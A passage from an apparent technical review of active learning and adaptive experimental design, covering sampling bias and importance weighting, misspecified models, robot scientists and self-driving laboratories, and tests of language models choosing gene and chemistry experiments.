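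The best cut-off lies between groups 1 and 2 and misclassifies only the left half of group 3, an error of 2.5%. The learner begins with a few random labels, then repeatedly queries the point nearest its current cut-off. Ten random labels have a 60% chance of including none from group 2. In that case, the first cut-off falls in group 3, about halfway between the two large groups, and so does every later query. The learner settles on the middle of group 3, where it misclassifies all of group 2, an error of 5%. More labels don't help, because the learner classifies group 2 as negative with high confidence and so never queries it.

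Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy is to group the unlabelled examples into clusters and choose examples to label at random within each cluster. The program splits a cluster when its labels turn out to be mixed, and samples less often from clusters that look pure. If a few nearly pure clusters cover the data, it needs a number of labels roughly proportional to the number of clusters. But it can waste labels on a mixed cluster that has no structure to find. If two clusters each hold half the data, one with 5% minority labels and the other evenly mixed, the program samples ten times as often from the mixed one, even if only the other would split into pure parts.

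### Weighting the labels

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, keep the uneven selection and correct for it afterwards. Their learner sees a stream of examples. It gives each one a probability $p_t$, buys the label with that probability, and gives any label it buys a weight of $1/p_t$. After $T$ examples, the estimated loss of a hypothesis $h$ is

$$L_T(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell\big(h(x_t), y_t\big)$$

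Here $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner requested label $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the loss $\ell$ can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The learner requests label $t$ with probability $p_t$ and, if it does, counts the example $1/p_t$ times, so on average each example counts once.

Suppose 1,000 examples arrive from the four groups, and the learner buys every label in group 3 and a tenth of the others. It buys 145 labels on average.

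| Cut-off | Mistakes in all 1,000 | Mistakes among the labels bought | Weighted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of group 3 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Between groups 1 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The raw labels favour the wrong cut-off. Weighting them corrects this, but only on average. In 11% of such streams, the learner buys two or fewer labels from group 2, and the weighted count also favours the wrong cut-off. If it bought only one label in 100 outside group 3, it would have none from group 2 about 60% of the time.

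The guarantee therefore depends on the smallest probability the learner uses, $p_{\min}$. For a finite family $H$ of hypotheses, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated loss is within

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

of the true loss. This margin shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, so the learner ends up with the best hypothesis in the family even if none is perfect. A $p_{\min}$ of 0.1 makes the margin ten times as wide as buying every label would. Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a rule for choosing the probabilities that needs no minimum. The learner keeps every hypothesis whose weighted loss is close to the lowest so far, and sets $p_t$ to the largest difference in loss between any two of them on the new example. Like A², it therefore skips any example on which they all agree.

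When a learner picks from a pool, each purchase changes the odds for the remaining examples. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. Suppose the pool has $N$ examples, the budget is $M$ labels, and the learner picked its $m$-th example with probability $q$. The weight of that label is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q} - 1\right)$$

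Under random choice, every weight is 1. With a pool of 1,000 examples and a budget of 100 labels, the first label gets a weight of 0.19 if its example was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random choice, and 1.90 if it was half as likely. Every unlabelled example must have some chance of selection, so a program that always picks the highest-scoring example has to add some randomness, for instance by picking at random in a small share of steps.

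These weights helped linear regression, where a model trained on a few weighted labels came close to the lowest possible error. They slightly hurt a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, even though they removed the bias from its estimated loss. Farquhar and colleagues explain the difference by overfitting. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training loss too low, while the selected examples are harder than average, which pushes the loss up. In the network, these two errors were about the same size and partly cancelled out, so removing the selection bias left the error from overfitting. Linear regression overfit little, so removing the selection bias clearly helped. They advise correcting the bias when the model can't overfit much or the classes are very unbalanced.

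### A straight line through a curve

Weights can't help if the learner never measures where its model is wrong. For a straight line between 0 and 10, the D-optimal plan for ten measurements puts five at each end. If the true curve is $y = x^2/10$, which is 0 at one end and 10 at the other, the fitted line approaches $y = x$. At $x = 5$, that line predicts 5, but the true value is 2.5. These measurements can't reveal the error, because a line can pass exactly through any two averages, and the remaining scatter is pure noise.

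Measurements spread evenly over the range would lead to the line $y = x - 1.67$, whose average squared error, excluding noise, is 0.56. The line through the ends has an error of 3.33, six times as much, and more measurements at the ends would not reduce it. No straight line can have an error below 0.56, so the choice of design accounts for the other 2.78.

Adapting to the outcomes doesn't fix this, because the best settings for fitting a straight line don't depend on them. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations that fitted a line, a parabola and a cubic to data from a parabola. Adaptive selection generalised worse than random sampling only for the line, the one model that could not match the truth. The damage grew as the model became more misspecified and shrank when the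 model assumed noisier measurements. The same pattern appeared in a simulated experiment on people's preferences, where the model was nonlinear and the outcomes did affect the designs.

Rainforth and colleagues trace the problem to the posterior, which captures uncertainty within the model but not uncertainty about whether the model is right. They report that adaptive designs occasionally get stuck repeating similar queries. In theory, gathering data with a wrong model does no harm if the data are then analysed with a correct one. ANDiE came close to this when the Weiss formula was used to choose the temperatures and a better-fitting model to estimate the transition. But the model used for the analysis is usually somewhat wrong too.

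When the model is wrong, a more informative experiment can do more harm than a less informative one. Callahan and Catanach (2026) show in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* that Blackwell's ordering of experiments fails in this case. The owner who believes that test A is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, loses 0.10 bits a run on average. If someone flips a random quarter of the readings, the owner expects 70% accuracy and gets 60%, but the average loss is only 0.004 bits a run. With a correct model, flipping readings at random could never improve the average result.

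### Designing for a model that may be wrong

The natural fix, according to Huan and colleagues, is to widen the model. Suppose the experimenter adds a possible bulge to the straight line. The bulge is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where its height has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\tau$. After five measurements at each end, the variance of the prediction is $0.2\sigma^2$ at an end and $0.1\sigma^2 + \tau^2$ in the middle. The program therefore puts the eleventh measurement in the middle if $\tau$ is more than about a third of the noise $\sigma$, so even mild doubt about the line is enough to move it there. A Gaussian process can represent a bulge of unknown shape, but a person, or more recently a language model, has to propose any more specific addition.

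Another repair is to reserve some measurements for points that maximizing the score would not select. If two of the ten measurements go in the middle, the variance of the slope rises by 25%, but the experimenter can compare the middle with the average of the ends. For the curve $x^2/10$, the gap is 2.5 with a standard error of $0.79\sigma$, so it would be clear if $\sigma$ were around 1. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) recommends a similar precaution in psychology, where the experimenter can require every participant to see a varied set of designs.

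Random designs can protect against modeling mistakes that nobody anticipated. *Experimental Design When N Equals One* (2026) simulated experiments that apply a treatment to a single subject at some times and not at others. When the analysis left out a trend over time, designs that switched in a regular cycle gave substantially biased estimates. Designs that switched at random stayed about as accurate as designs that assigned each period independently at random. Both the regular and the random designs still performed well when the model was wrong about the errors or about how long the treatment's effects lasted.

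Several recent methods change the score. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats design as a game in which the experimenter chooses how to pick designs, and an opponent then chooses the true process that makes them least informative, within a limited distance of the model. The solution is a more cautious version of the EIG and a softer form of Bayes' rule that raises each likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, a "faulty" reading from test A multiplies the odds of a fault by 3 instead of 9, which gives a probability of 75%. If the test is really right 70% of the time, an owner who updates this way gains 0.11 bits on average instead of losing 0.10.

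In a simulated comparison of two success rates, where the counts varied more than the model assumed, the typical error of the estimates was 0.106 with the standard method and 0.071 with the worst-case method at $\alpha = 0.115$. On a straight-line problem with occasional extreme readings, the best improvement was only 4%. The experimenter has to choose $\alpha$ before seeing any data, and in the first problem lowering it below 0.115 raised the error again. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* uses a similar worst case but varies only the prior.

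*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the likelihood with a loss function that can give little weight to readings far from what the model predicts. In an example where some readings were corrupted, standard adaptive design failed to locate two hidden sources, but the loss-based method found both. The loss-based method also did better on a drug-concentration problem where half the readings were likely to be outliers, but it did worse than the standard method when the model was right. The standard method worked well in the source search when the assumed noise was only slightly wrong.

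*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) proposes a score that multiplies the EIG by two factors. One is larger when the set of inputs resembles those the model will have to predict. The other is larger for inputs where the current fit differs from a second fit, trained to match the data but disagree with the first. This score had the lowest prediction error in three simulations, including one that fitted a line to a parabola. It did much worse in the tests by Barlas and colleagues, where it trailed most other methods in the source search even when the model was right. On the drug problem with a wrong model, its errors were so large that Barlas and colleagues left them off the main chart. A score that protects against one kind of wrong model may therefore not help with another. All this evidence comes from small simulations in which the researchers knew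 how the model was wrong.

### Data that outlast the model

Labelled data often remain in use after the model that selected them is obsolete. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested whether data selected by one model help train another. They used a support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM) to classify short texts. Each model selected the examples it was least certain about. They then trained every model on each selection. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy with a fifth of the pool labelled, averaged over ten runs.

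| Dataset | Random | Chosen by SVM | Chosen by CNN | Chosen by LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 67.2 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| Subjective or objective | 86.7 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| Types of question | 71.5 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| Customer reviews | 68.0 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 66.3 |

Across three models, four datasets and two budgets, a model did better when trained on data it had selected itself than on random data in 17 of 24 cases. When trained on another model's selection, it did better than on random data in 20 of 48 cases and worse in 27. Many of the differences are under a point, so some are probably noise. Selections transferred better between models when the task was finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Training on another model's selection then beat training on random data in seven of eight cases and tied in the eighth, with gains of up to 1.6 points.

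Settles warned in 2009 that a training set built by active learning is tied to the kind of model used to select it. According to *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023), researchers still rarely check whether the selected data also help a different model. A team that expects to change models may therefore be better off labeling randomly chosen examples, unless active learning greatly reduces the labeling needed for the first model.

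### Keeping a random test set

Error rates measured on selected examples are misleading because those examples are harder than average. The usual practice is to set aside a random sample for testing and never select training examples from it. Lowell and colleagues reserved a fifth of each text-classification dataset this way. In a simulation the labels already exist, but in a real project the test labels come out of the same budget as the training labels. If a classifier's true error rate is 5%, measuring it to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 random labels, and measuring it to within 2 points takes about 460. By comparison, Lewis and Gale trained their classifiers with only 999 labels.

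Finding the best selection rule also takes randomly sampled data, and Lowell and colleagues point out that collecting enough of it defeats the purpose of active learning. They also found that the best rule varied from one dataset to another, so a team can't safely rely on a published comparison to choose one.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest sampling test examples unevenly and correcting the estimate with weights. Overfitting is no longer a concern at that stage, so the correction usually helps. Suppose the classifier is confident on 80% of inputs, with a 1% error rate, and unsure on the rest, with a 21% error rate, so its overall error rate is again 5%. Testing 500 random examples from each group, and giving each confident example four times the weight of an unsure one, measures the overall rate to within 1 point with 1,000 labels, instead of the 1,800 needed when sampling all inputs at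 random.

Rare categories are the hardest to test. If one text in a thousand is relevant, 1,800 random labels include about two relevant texts, far too few to estimate the share of relevant texts that the classifier finds. Sampling more heavily from texts that the classifier rates as possibly relevant helps, but a relevant text that it confidently rejects will still rarely appear in the test sample, and will have a very large weight when it does.

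## Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and from datasets whose labels already existed. In a physical laboratory, each result takes time and materials, measurements can fail, and people or programs can misread the results. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes Ross King's first robot scientist, one of the earliest laboratories in which a program chose the experiments. The robot's task was to work out what individual yeast genes do.

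### Finding out what a gene does

Yeast needs the aromatic amino acids (tryptophan, phenylalanine and tyrosine) to grow. It makes them through a branching chain of reactions, and most of the steps need their own enzyme. If biologists delete the gene for one of these enzymes, the chain breaks and the yeast no longer grows on a basic medium. Adding a chemical normally made after the break can restore growth, so the additions that work show where the break is.

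*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives the example of a strain that lacks the gene YPR060C. The strain does not grow on the basic medium, even with added chorismate, but it does grow with added prephenate, the next chemical in the chain. The gene must therefore code for the enzyme that turns chorismate into prephenate. Phenylpyruvate comes later in the chain but does not restore growth, because it leads only to phenylalanine and the strain also needs tyrosine.

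Each hypothesis linked a gene to an enzyme, and each experiment combined a strain with a medium. The program's logical model of the chain predicted growth if the chemicals in the medium could lead to all three amino acids, so the program could predict the outcome of any experiment under any hypothesis.

King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, explain how the program chose. It estimated the total cost of finding the answer if it ran experiment $t$ next, and picked the experiment with the lowest estimate:

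$$C_t + \bar{C}\,\big[\,p_t\, J_{\text{growth}} + (1 - p_t)\, J_{\text{no growth}}\,\big], \qquad J = -\sum_h p(h)\,\lfloor \log_2 p(h) \rfloor$$

Here $C_t$ is the price of the experiment, $\bar{C}$ is the average price of the others still available, and $p_t$ is the probability of growth. $J$ estimates the number of further experiments needed to single out one of the hypotheses that would remain. It is the entropy of those hypotheses, with each logarithm rounded down to a whole number because a laboratory can't run part of an experiment.

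Suppose eight hypotheses are equally probable and the other experiments cost 100 units on average. Adding anthranilate costs 10 and would separate one hypothesis from the other seven. Adding tryptophan costs 53 and would split them four and four. With anthranilate, there is a 7/8 chance of needing about three more experiments, so the estimated total is 10 + 7/8 × 300 = 272.5. With tryptophan, two more experiments are enough, so the total is 53 + 200 = 253. The program would choose tryptophan, although it costs more than five times as much as anthranilate.

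Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the main test, which used eight genes and nine chemicals with relative prices from 10 to 9,375. The robot could add one chemical or a pair, which makes 45 mixtures for each gene and 360 possible experiments. Each strategy had five rounds. In this test, King and colleagues measured the savings mentioned earlier, threefold over always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredfold over choosing at random.

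Much of the hundredfold saving comes from avoiding one chemical, phosphoenolpyruvate, which costs 9,375. It is in a fifth of the mixtures and accounts for nearly 90% of the average price of a random experiment. Five randomly chosen mixtures for a gene include it about 70% of the time, so any rule that avoided it would have saved a great deal. The comparison with the cheapest-first rule is better evidence for the selection method, because that rule also avoids expensive chemicals.

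Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists also tried the task. According to Craven, the best of them needed about as many rounds as the robot to reach a given accuracy, and the difference was not significant.

This test was easier in one respect because biologists already knew the pathway, so the right answers were among the hypotheses. It was harder in others. The growth readings had about 25% noise, mostly because the equipment was not sterile and samples contaminated each other, and a person still had to move the trays in and out of the incubators. For five of the eight genes, the program could not narrow the answer to a single enzyme because the chemicals needed to distinguish the remaining hypotheses were not available.

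### From known answers to new ones

King's next robot, Adam, looked for genes that biologists had not yet identified. These genes encode the enzymes for certain reactions known to occur in yeast. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* explains that Adam proposed candidates using a model of yeast's metabolism and searches for similar genes in other organisms. It then tested the candidates by growing strains that lacked them. Adam could start about 1,000 experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*.

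Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Craven reports that, at the 5% significance level, it confirmed 12 hypotheses that had no earlier supporting evidence. Testing 20 false hypotheses at that level would confirm about one by chance. King, Rowland and colleagues, in *The automation of science* (2009), also confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments.

Eve, the robot that followed Adam, screened compounds as possible drugs but could not change its screening tests or targets. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* reports that it found new drug candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, a parasite that causes malaria. King regards Adam as the ancestor of machines that reason about explicit hypotheses, and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories, which search for good results within a space that people have defined.

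In 2020, a mobile robot in Andrew Cooper's laboratory at Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days to find mixtures that produce hydrogen from water and light. Bayesian optimisation guided the search over ten variables, and the best mixtures were six times as active as the initial ones. The same year, Gilad Kusne and colleagues used a program called CAMEO to choose which alloys to measure with X-rays. It found a new material for computer memory among 177 compositions in 19 rounds of measurement.

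### How much faster, and how much better

Finding a good material after 19 measurements does not show that a laboratory's choices helped, since other methods might have found it just as quickly. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two measures of how much the choices helped, both of which compare the laboratory's campaign with a reference campaign, such as one that chooses experiments at random.

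The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the reference needs to reach a target, divided by the number the laboratory needs. If random choice takes 60 experiments to reach a yield of 80% and the laboratory takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6. The enhancement factor is the laboratory's best result divided by the reference's best result after the same number of experiments. If the laboratory has reached 90% after 20 experiments and random choice has reached 60%, the enhancement factor is 1.5.

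Random choice is a convenient reference because its progress depends only on how common good results are. If $F(y)$ is the share of all possible designs whose result is below $y$, the typical best result after $n$ random experiments satisfies

$$F(y)^n = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For a design in the top 1%, this gives 69 experiments. A laboratory with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12.

No method can raise the enhancement factor above the best possible result divided by the median, because one random experiment typically gives the median result. If a typical material scores 50 and the best possible one scores 100, the factor can't exceed 2. The factor also depends on the units. A material that works up to 50 °C looks twice as good as one that works up to 25 °C, but on the kelvin scale the ratio is 1.08. The acceleration factor avoids the problem with units but depends on the target.

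The number of experiments a self-driving laboratory saves can depend heavily on the target it has to reach. A laboratory called BEAR searched for tough plastic structures with four adjustable dimensions, and was compared with a grid search of 600 designs, each tested three times. BEAR needed 18 times fewer experiments than the grid search to reach the grid's best result, and 56 times fewer to reach the best result that Bayesian optimisation found within a time limit.

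Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, and only about 40% included any comparison with a reference. The 33 acceleration factors they list range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Some of these factors come from comparisons with grids, human experts or another algorithm, so the median does not mean "six times faster than random", as it is often read. Laboratories that did no better than the reference may also be less likely to publish a comparison.

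Only seven of the 33 factors come from running both campaigns with real experiments, and their median is 18. Another 19 come from replaying a campaign on existing results, with a median of 5, and the remaining seven come from simulations, with a median of 7.4. The factor of 100 comes from a replay in a model fitted to experimental data, where a laboratory called Ada took 100 steps to match 10,000 random ones in making palladium films that conduct well and need little heating.

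Some of the high speed-up factors depend on which experiments are counted. Smart Dope, a laboratory that makes light-emitting nanocrystals, ran 150 experiments spread evenly over nine variables and then let Bayesian optimisation choose the next ones. After four rounds it had beaten the best of the 150, with a light yield of 158% against 151%. (A yield above 100% is possible because one absorbed photon can produce two.) The listed factor of 37.5 is 150 divided by 4, but the program used the results of the 150 to choose those four rounds, so the search took 154 experiments in total. The higher yield is a real improvement, but it is little evidence that the whole search was 37.5 times faster.

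Adesiji and colleagues also found that the enhancement factor rises early in a campaign, peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, and then declines. With four variables, the peak would come after 40 to 80 experiments. The factor declines because random choice eventually covers enough of the space to find good designs too, while the laboratory has little left to gain. The peak marks the laboratory's largest lead over random choice, but its best result may still be improving at that point, so the peak is not a stopping rule.

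The height of the peak varies widely, partly because researchers use the same name for two different measures. Studies that compare the best property found report peaks between 1 and 2, while those that count the good designs each campaign found report much higher peaks, up to 23.

To see what affects these numbers, they simulated Bayesian optimisation on functions of two variables with a single peak. Making the peak higher relative to the rest of the function raised the enhancement factor but hardly changed the acceleration factor. The number of experiments needed rose roughly in proportion to the steepest slope of the peak. Noise slowed the search most when the peak was steep. The simulations reached their largest lead after about as many experiments as real laboratories did, although a single smooth peak is much simpler than most chemistry.

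### When the laboratory misreads its results

All these measures depend on the laboratory's readings being correct. The best-known dispute over such readings involves the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. The A-Lab combined computed predictions, recipes learned from the scientific literature and a robot that mixes and heats powders. When a recipe failed to produce the target compound, active learning proposed another. A program compared the X-ray pattern of each product with the one expected for the target. In 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new inorganic materials in 17 days.

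Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and other chemists re-examined the 43 products that the team counted as successes and concluded that none was a new material. They argued that the automatic fits to the X-ray patterns were often poor and that about two thirds of the products were probably known compounds. In the predicted structures, each element has its own positions in the crystal, while in the known versions different elements share positions at random. The two arrangements can produce similar X-ray patterns, and the program did not test for the second.

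Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that a person could fit the patterns better, but that the work was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* later published a correction. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) judges that, after the correction, the A-Lab is best described as having made its target compounds under revised identification criteria, and does not regard the discovery of 43 new materials as settled.

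Both descriptions can be true, because a compound can be a target on the laboratory's list and also one that chemists had made before. The critics objected to how the laboratory interpreted its products and to its claim of novelty, and their case did not depend on how it chose its recipes. But interpretation affects later choices, because a program that records a failed synthesis as a success stops looking for a better recipe and passes the error on to any model that learns from its records. Scoring rules for experiments assume that any error in the outcome is noise that the model describes. An interpretation method that can only return expected answers breaks that assumption, and more experiments of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

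King and colleagues could check Adam's results by repeating the growth tests by hand. Checking a new crystal structure is harder because it takes a specialist and often a better sample. A laboratory that makes several materials a day can therefore produce claims faster than people can check them, unless it sets aside part of its budget for checking.

### Stopping a sample halfway

Bayesian optimisation usually treats an experiment as a single step that takes in settings and returns a result. Many real experiments have several stages. A laboratory making a solar cell, for instance, deposits the layers one after another and can measure the cell's efficiency only at the end. But it could examine each layer along the way and abandon the cell if an early layer is bad.

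Suppose making and scanning a sample costs 1 unit, finishing and testing it costs another 10, and one sample in ten scans well enough to be worth finishing. Taking all ten through to testing costs 110 units, while scanning all ten and finishing only the good one costs 20. The saving depends on how well the scan predicts the final result, which the laboratory has to learn as it goes.

Torresi and Friederich (2026), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, describe a method that does this. It fits one Gaussian process to each stage, and each takes the measurement from the stage before as an input. To score a new sample with two stages, it simulates the intermediate measurements $m_1$ that the first stage could produce and averages the expected improvement (EI) of finishing the sample:

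$$\alpha(x_1, x_2) = \mathbb{E}_{m_1}\big[\,\mathrm{EI}(x_2 \mid m_1)\,\big]$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the settings of the two stages. The program also keeps an inventory of half-finished samples. Their $m_1$ is already known, so the score for each is the EI of the last stage. At every step the program compares the scores and either starts a new sample or continues a half-finished one.

They tested the method on four searches for molecules with extreme properties, using existing datasets. In two of the searches, the cheap measurement was a rough quantum calculation that cost about a tenth as much as the accurate one. In the third, which sought the least soluble molecules, it was a quantity that software computes at almost no cost. In the fourth, it was a simulation that cost about a fiftieth as much as an experiment. In all but the fourth, the method found a molecule in the top 1% with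 half the budget that ordinary Bayesian optimisation needed.

Being able to abandon a sample partway through was important. Torresi and Friederich also tried a method that uses the same chain of models but finishes every sample, and in the fourth search it did worse than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. In a simulated three-stage process where the program received only half of each stage's output, both alternatives did no better than random choice, while the new method still did clearly better.

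Dividing each score by the cost of its stage made the results worse. Torresi and Friederich suspect that this discouraged costly but informative steps, as happens when expected improvement is divided by cost. They got the best results by treating all stages as equally costly. To keep the program from running low-cost stages indefinitely, they also required at least one final measurement for every five at the previous stage.

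All of this work used simulated functions and existing datasets, so nobody has yet shown the saving in a running laboratory. For solubility, Torresi and Friederich point out that the easier quantity takes so little computation that a chemist could calculate it for every molecule and skip the adaptive part. A half-finished sample on a shelf may also change after the robot measures it.

### Language models at the bench

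Several laboratories have begun to let a language model choose experiments. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested one on a plate of 28 small wells, each a different attempt to make an orange dye. Six oxidising agents, each at four strengths, filled 24 wells, and the other four were controls. The model had to find the well with the most dye. It used a chromatography instrument, which separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample and could analyse one well per injection.

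Liu and colleagues measured the whole plate first and then replayed the results, revealing each well's result only after the agent had picked that well. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 on average. In every replay with a budget of eight or more injections, the agent identified the best well.

That is a reduction of about half, but random order is an easy baseline to beat here. The best well held potassium permanganate at its highest strength. Trying each of the six reagents at its highest strength first would have found it within six injections, while working up from the lowest strength would have taken at least 19. Simple plans can therefore do much better or much worse than random order on this plate, and the agent's result fell between them. Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with such plans or with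 Bayesian optimisation, and they say that a fair test would need both.

The budget also changed how the agent searched. When it had 28 injections, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at the 21st injection. That was a single run, but the behavior fits the instructions, since an agent that can measure every well doesn't need to find the best one early.

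*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compares a language model with Bayesian optimisation in a small laboratory that mixes dyes to match the colour spectrum of a target. Each method ran one campaign on each of three targets, and five of the six campaigns matched the target to within measurement error. The Bayesian optimiser's first campaign began with 12 random mixtures, and its best match improved steadily once the optimiser started choosing the mixtures. The language model also had access to Bayesian optimisation software but never used it. Three campaigns per method on one simple task are too few to settle which method is better.

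### Whether Bayesian optimisation suits real laboratories

Critics of self-driving laboratories argue that Bayesian optimisation works for problems with a few adjustable numbers, and that most chemistry is not like that. The list compiled by Adesiji and colleagues gives one way to check the first part. They report that the acceleration factor tends to rise with the number of variables, because random choice suffers more than active learning does as the space grows. Grouping the 33 factors by number of variables gives:

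| Variables | Reported factors | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | – |
| 3 | 6 | 3.3 | 1.3–25 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 | 1.4–100 |
| 5 to 7 | 9 | 5 | 2–61 |
| 8 to 10 | 4 | 11.5 | 5–37.5 |

The rise is uneven, and the last row includes Smart Dope's 37.5. Still, the advantage persists as variables are added, at least up to ten, the most in the list. Claims about laboratories with 50 or 100 adjustable settings must rest on simulations.

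Adesiji and colleagues describe a study in which 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser each tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten variables, using results that a robot had collected earlier. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. The chemists may have led early because they knew roughly where to start and the optimiser did not.

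For this reason, laboratories with many variables often introduce the optimiser gradually. *Agentic Discovery of Cryomicroneedle Formulations* (2026) describes a wet-laboratory search for the ingredients of frozen microneedles that began with random formulations within practical limits. The paper explains that trusting the model at the outset could have steered the search towards errors inherited from the published data the model started with, or towards regions where its uncertainty estimates were unreliable. Bayesian optimisation took over gradually as the laboratory's own results accumulated.

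The second part of the criticism, about problems that aren't a list of numbers, is harder to answer. In *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed laboratories that work on gels, polymers and similar materials, and found that Bayesian optimisation suits cases where each trial is a separate question, such as which proportions to mix. For many of these materials, the result also depends on the order of mixing, the heating schedule and how long the sample rested. A procedure with 32 steps and four options for each has about $2 \times 10^{19}$ versions, and the effect of an early step may show only at the end.

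Planning methods and reinforcement learning are designed for such problems, but they usually need far more trials than a laboratory can run. Chen and colleagues therefore expect them to depend on simulators and records of past experiments. Many laboratories instead reduce the procedure to a few numbers, such as a peak temperature and a heating rate, and optimise those. Bayesian optimisation is then often hard to beat, but it can find only procedures that the chosen numbers can describe.

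## Language models as choosers of experiments

A language model can suggest promising genes or reagents before the first measurement, when a surrogate model has no data to fit, because its training text covers much of the published literature. It can also propose hypotheses and experiments that nobody listed in advance. But choosing experiments one after another also requires using earlier results to choose later experiments, and in tests up to 2025 language models hardly adjusted their choices as results arrived.

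### Whether results change the next choice

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested how a language model chooses experiments when it sees real results and when it sees scrambled ones. They replayed five published screens. In each screen, biologists had turned down more than 18,000 human genes one at a time and measured an effect, such as how much of an immune signal the cells produced. In each of five rounds, the model picked 128 genes and then saw their measurements. The aim was to find as many hits, or genes with a large effect, as possible. In the scrambled version, a program paired each gene with another gene's measurement before the model saw the results.

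| Screen | Random choice | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true results | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scrambled results | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 24 | 59 | 58 | 110 |
| IFNG | 26 | 79 | 79 | 98 |
| Carnevale | 35 | 44 | 42 | 51 |
| Sanchez | 32 | 32 | 34 | 75 |
| Sanchez Down | 35 | 52 | 58 | 87 |

The language model did much better than random choice on the first two screens, but it found as many hits when given scrambled results as when given true ones. Its lead therefore came from background knowledge. A linear model with an upper confidence bound as its acquisition function beat the language model on every screen. Classical methods weren't always better, though, since a Gaussian process did worse than random choice on four of the five screens.

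Gupta and colleagues then used the language model only to name five genes per round, and a program filled the batch with the untested genes most similar to those five. With the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, the best version of this method found 179 hits on the IL2 screen. It found 76 when it started from random genes instead, so the model's knowledge was useful. In two of three searches for molecules with extreme properties, the linear model still did better. Gupta and colleagues had expected language models to do worse on molecules, because far less is written about any one molecule than about any one human gene.

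Later models do seem to use results. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026), Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues ran the same kind of test on records of about 8,000 gene knockouts, with ten rounds of 100 genes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 20.4 hits on average without seeing any results, 29.3 with true results and 18.4 with scrambled ones. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, gained only 1.7 hits from true results. However, about 45% of the genes it proposed were real but not in the library, and the program replaced them with random ones, so it may have made sensible choices that were never tested. The prompt also listed the most common opening letters among the names of successful genes. Related genes often share those letters, and the largest gains came where hits were concentrated in gene families, so the prompt accounts for some of the improvement.

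In *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses which genes to test in the first three of ten rounds, and a network trained on 1,349 earlier gene screens chooses them in the rest. On 20 newer screens, the combination found 27.7% of the hits after testing about 5% of the genes, 5.67 times as many as random choice and more than either part found alone. All the language models tested did worse without the hit labels.

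The benefit doesn't extend to every task. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) replayed 36 protein experiments in which a language model adjusted a prediction program and its selection rule after every 96 measurements. On the main measure, these adjustments had no detectable advantage over random ones.

### Scoring questions with the model's own predictions

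Another approach lets a formula choose the next experiment and uses the language model only to supply what the formula needs. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tried this on Twenty Questions, where a player has to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or object from yes-or-no answers. The questions are the designs and the answers are the outcomes. Each turn has five steps:

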